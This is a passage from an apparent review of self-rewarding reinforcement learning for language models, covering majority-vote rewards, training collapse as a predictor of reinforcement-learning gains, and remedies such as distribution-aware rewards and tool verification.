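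Intuitor's errors are shared across questions because it favours confident responses on every question. Its cosine was 0.90, or 0.97 after correcting for response length. On two Llama models, it was only 0.76 to 0.79 even with the correction.

Majority vote still did not fully replace true answers. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of a vote among 64 responses on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true answers. The accuracy of single responses rose by about 24 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26 with true answers. Majority-vote training therefore mainly made single responses agree with the vote, as the sharpening theorem predicts.

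Ding's findings and those of Wilson and colleagues can both be right, because they concern different stages of training. The main runs of Wilson and colleagues lasted only 20 steps, and most errors still cancelled over that period. The errors at different steps did tend slightly to point the same way, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards. A bias that small does little harm at first, but it might grow over hundreds of steps through the mechanism Ding describes.

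### The collapse point as a predictor

He and colleagues also propose using the collapse to predict which of several models will improve most from reinforcement learning, without fully training each one. They train each model briefly with the majority-vote reward and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. A model whose confident answers are usually right should take longer to reach that point.

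In a comparison of seven models from three families, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with true answers. The collapse point predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success rate in 256 tries with its success rate in one. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, measuring the collapse point for all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training.

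There were only seven models, and their collapse points formed two clusters, at 14 to 22 steps and at 112 to 195. The test can evidently tell poor candidates from good ones, but the evidence that it can rank similar models is weaker. He and colleagues also say the test needs no true answers. But they define reward accuracy by comparing the vote's rewards with the true ones, so someone without an answer key would need another sign of collapse.

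### Remedies that add outside evidence

Several methods from 2026 try to make the vote more reliable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the majority vote for keeping only the winning answer, so that a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. It bases the reward on the whole distribution of answers instead. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement is strong. When agreement is weak, it marks some answers as wrong instead of picking a winner. Both methods can reduce the harm from narrow votes, but neither can detect an error that nearly all the responses share.

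*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it. More generally, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become more open to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. When true answers are available, uncertainty can even be worth emphasising. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) give more weight to responses with high entropy in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*.

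He and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic, so the model checked its own solutions and its verdicts served as the reward. The reward became less accurate around step 200, when the model was finding wrong solutions that its own check accepted, but its accuracy then recovered while true performance kept rising. This reward worked much better than one based on the model's confidence, but it depended on the model's ability to follow the checking instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two versions of the instructions, whereas the instruction-tuned version of the model succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.
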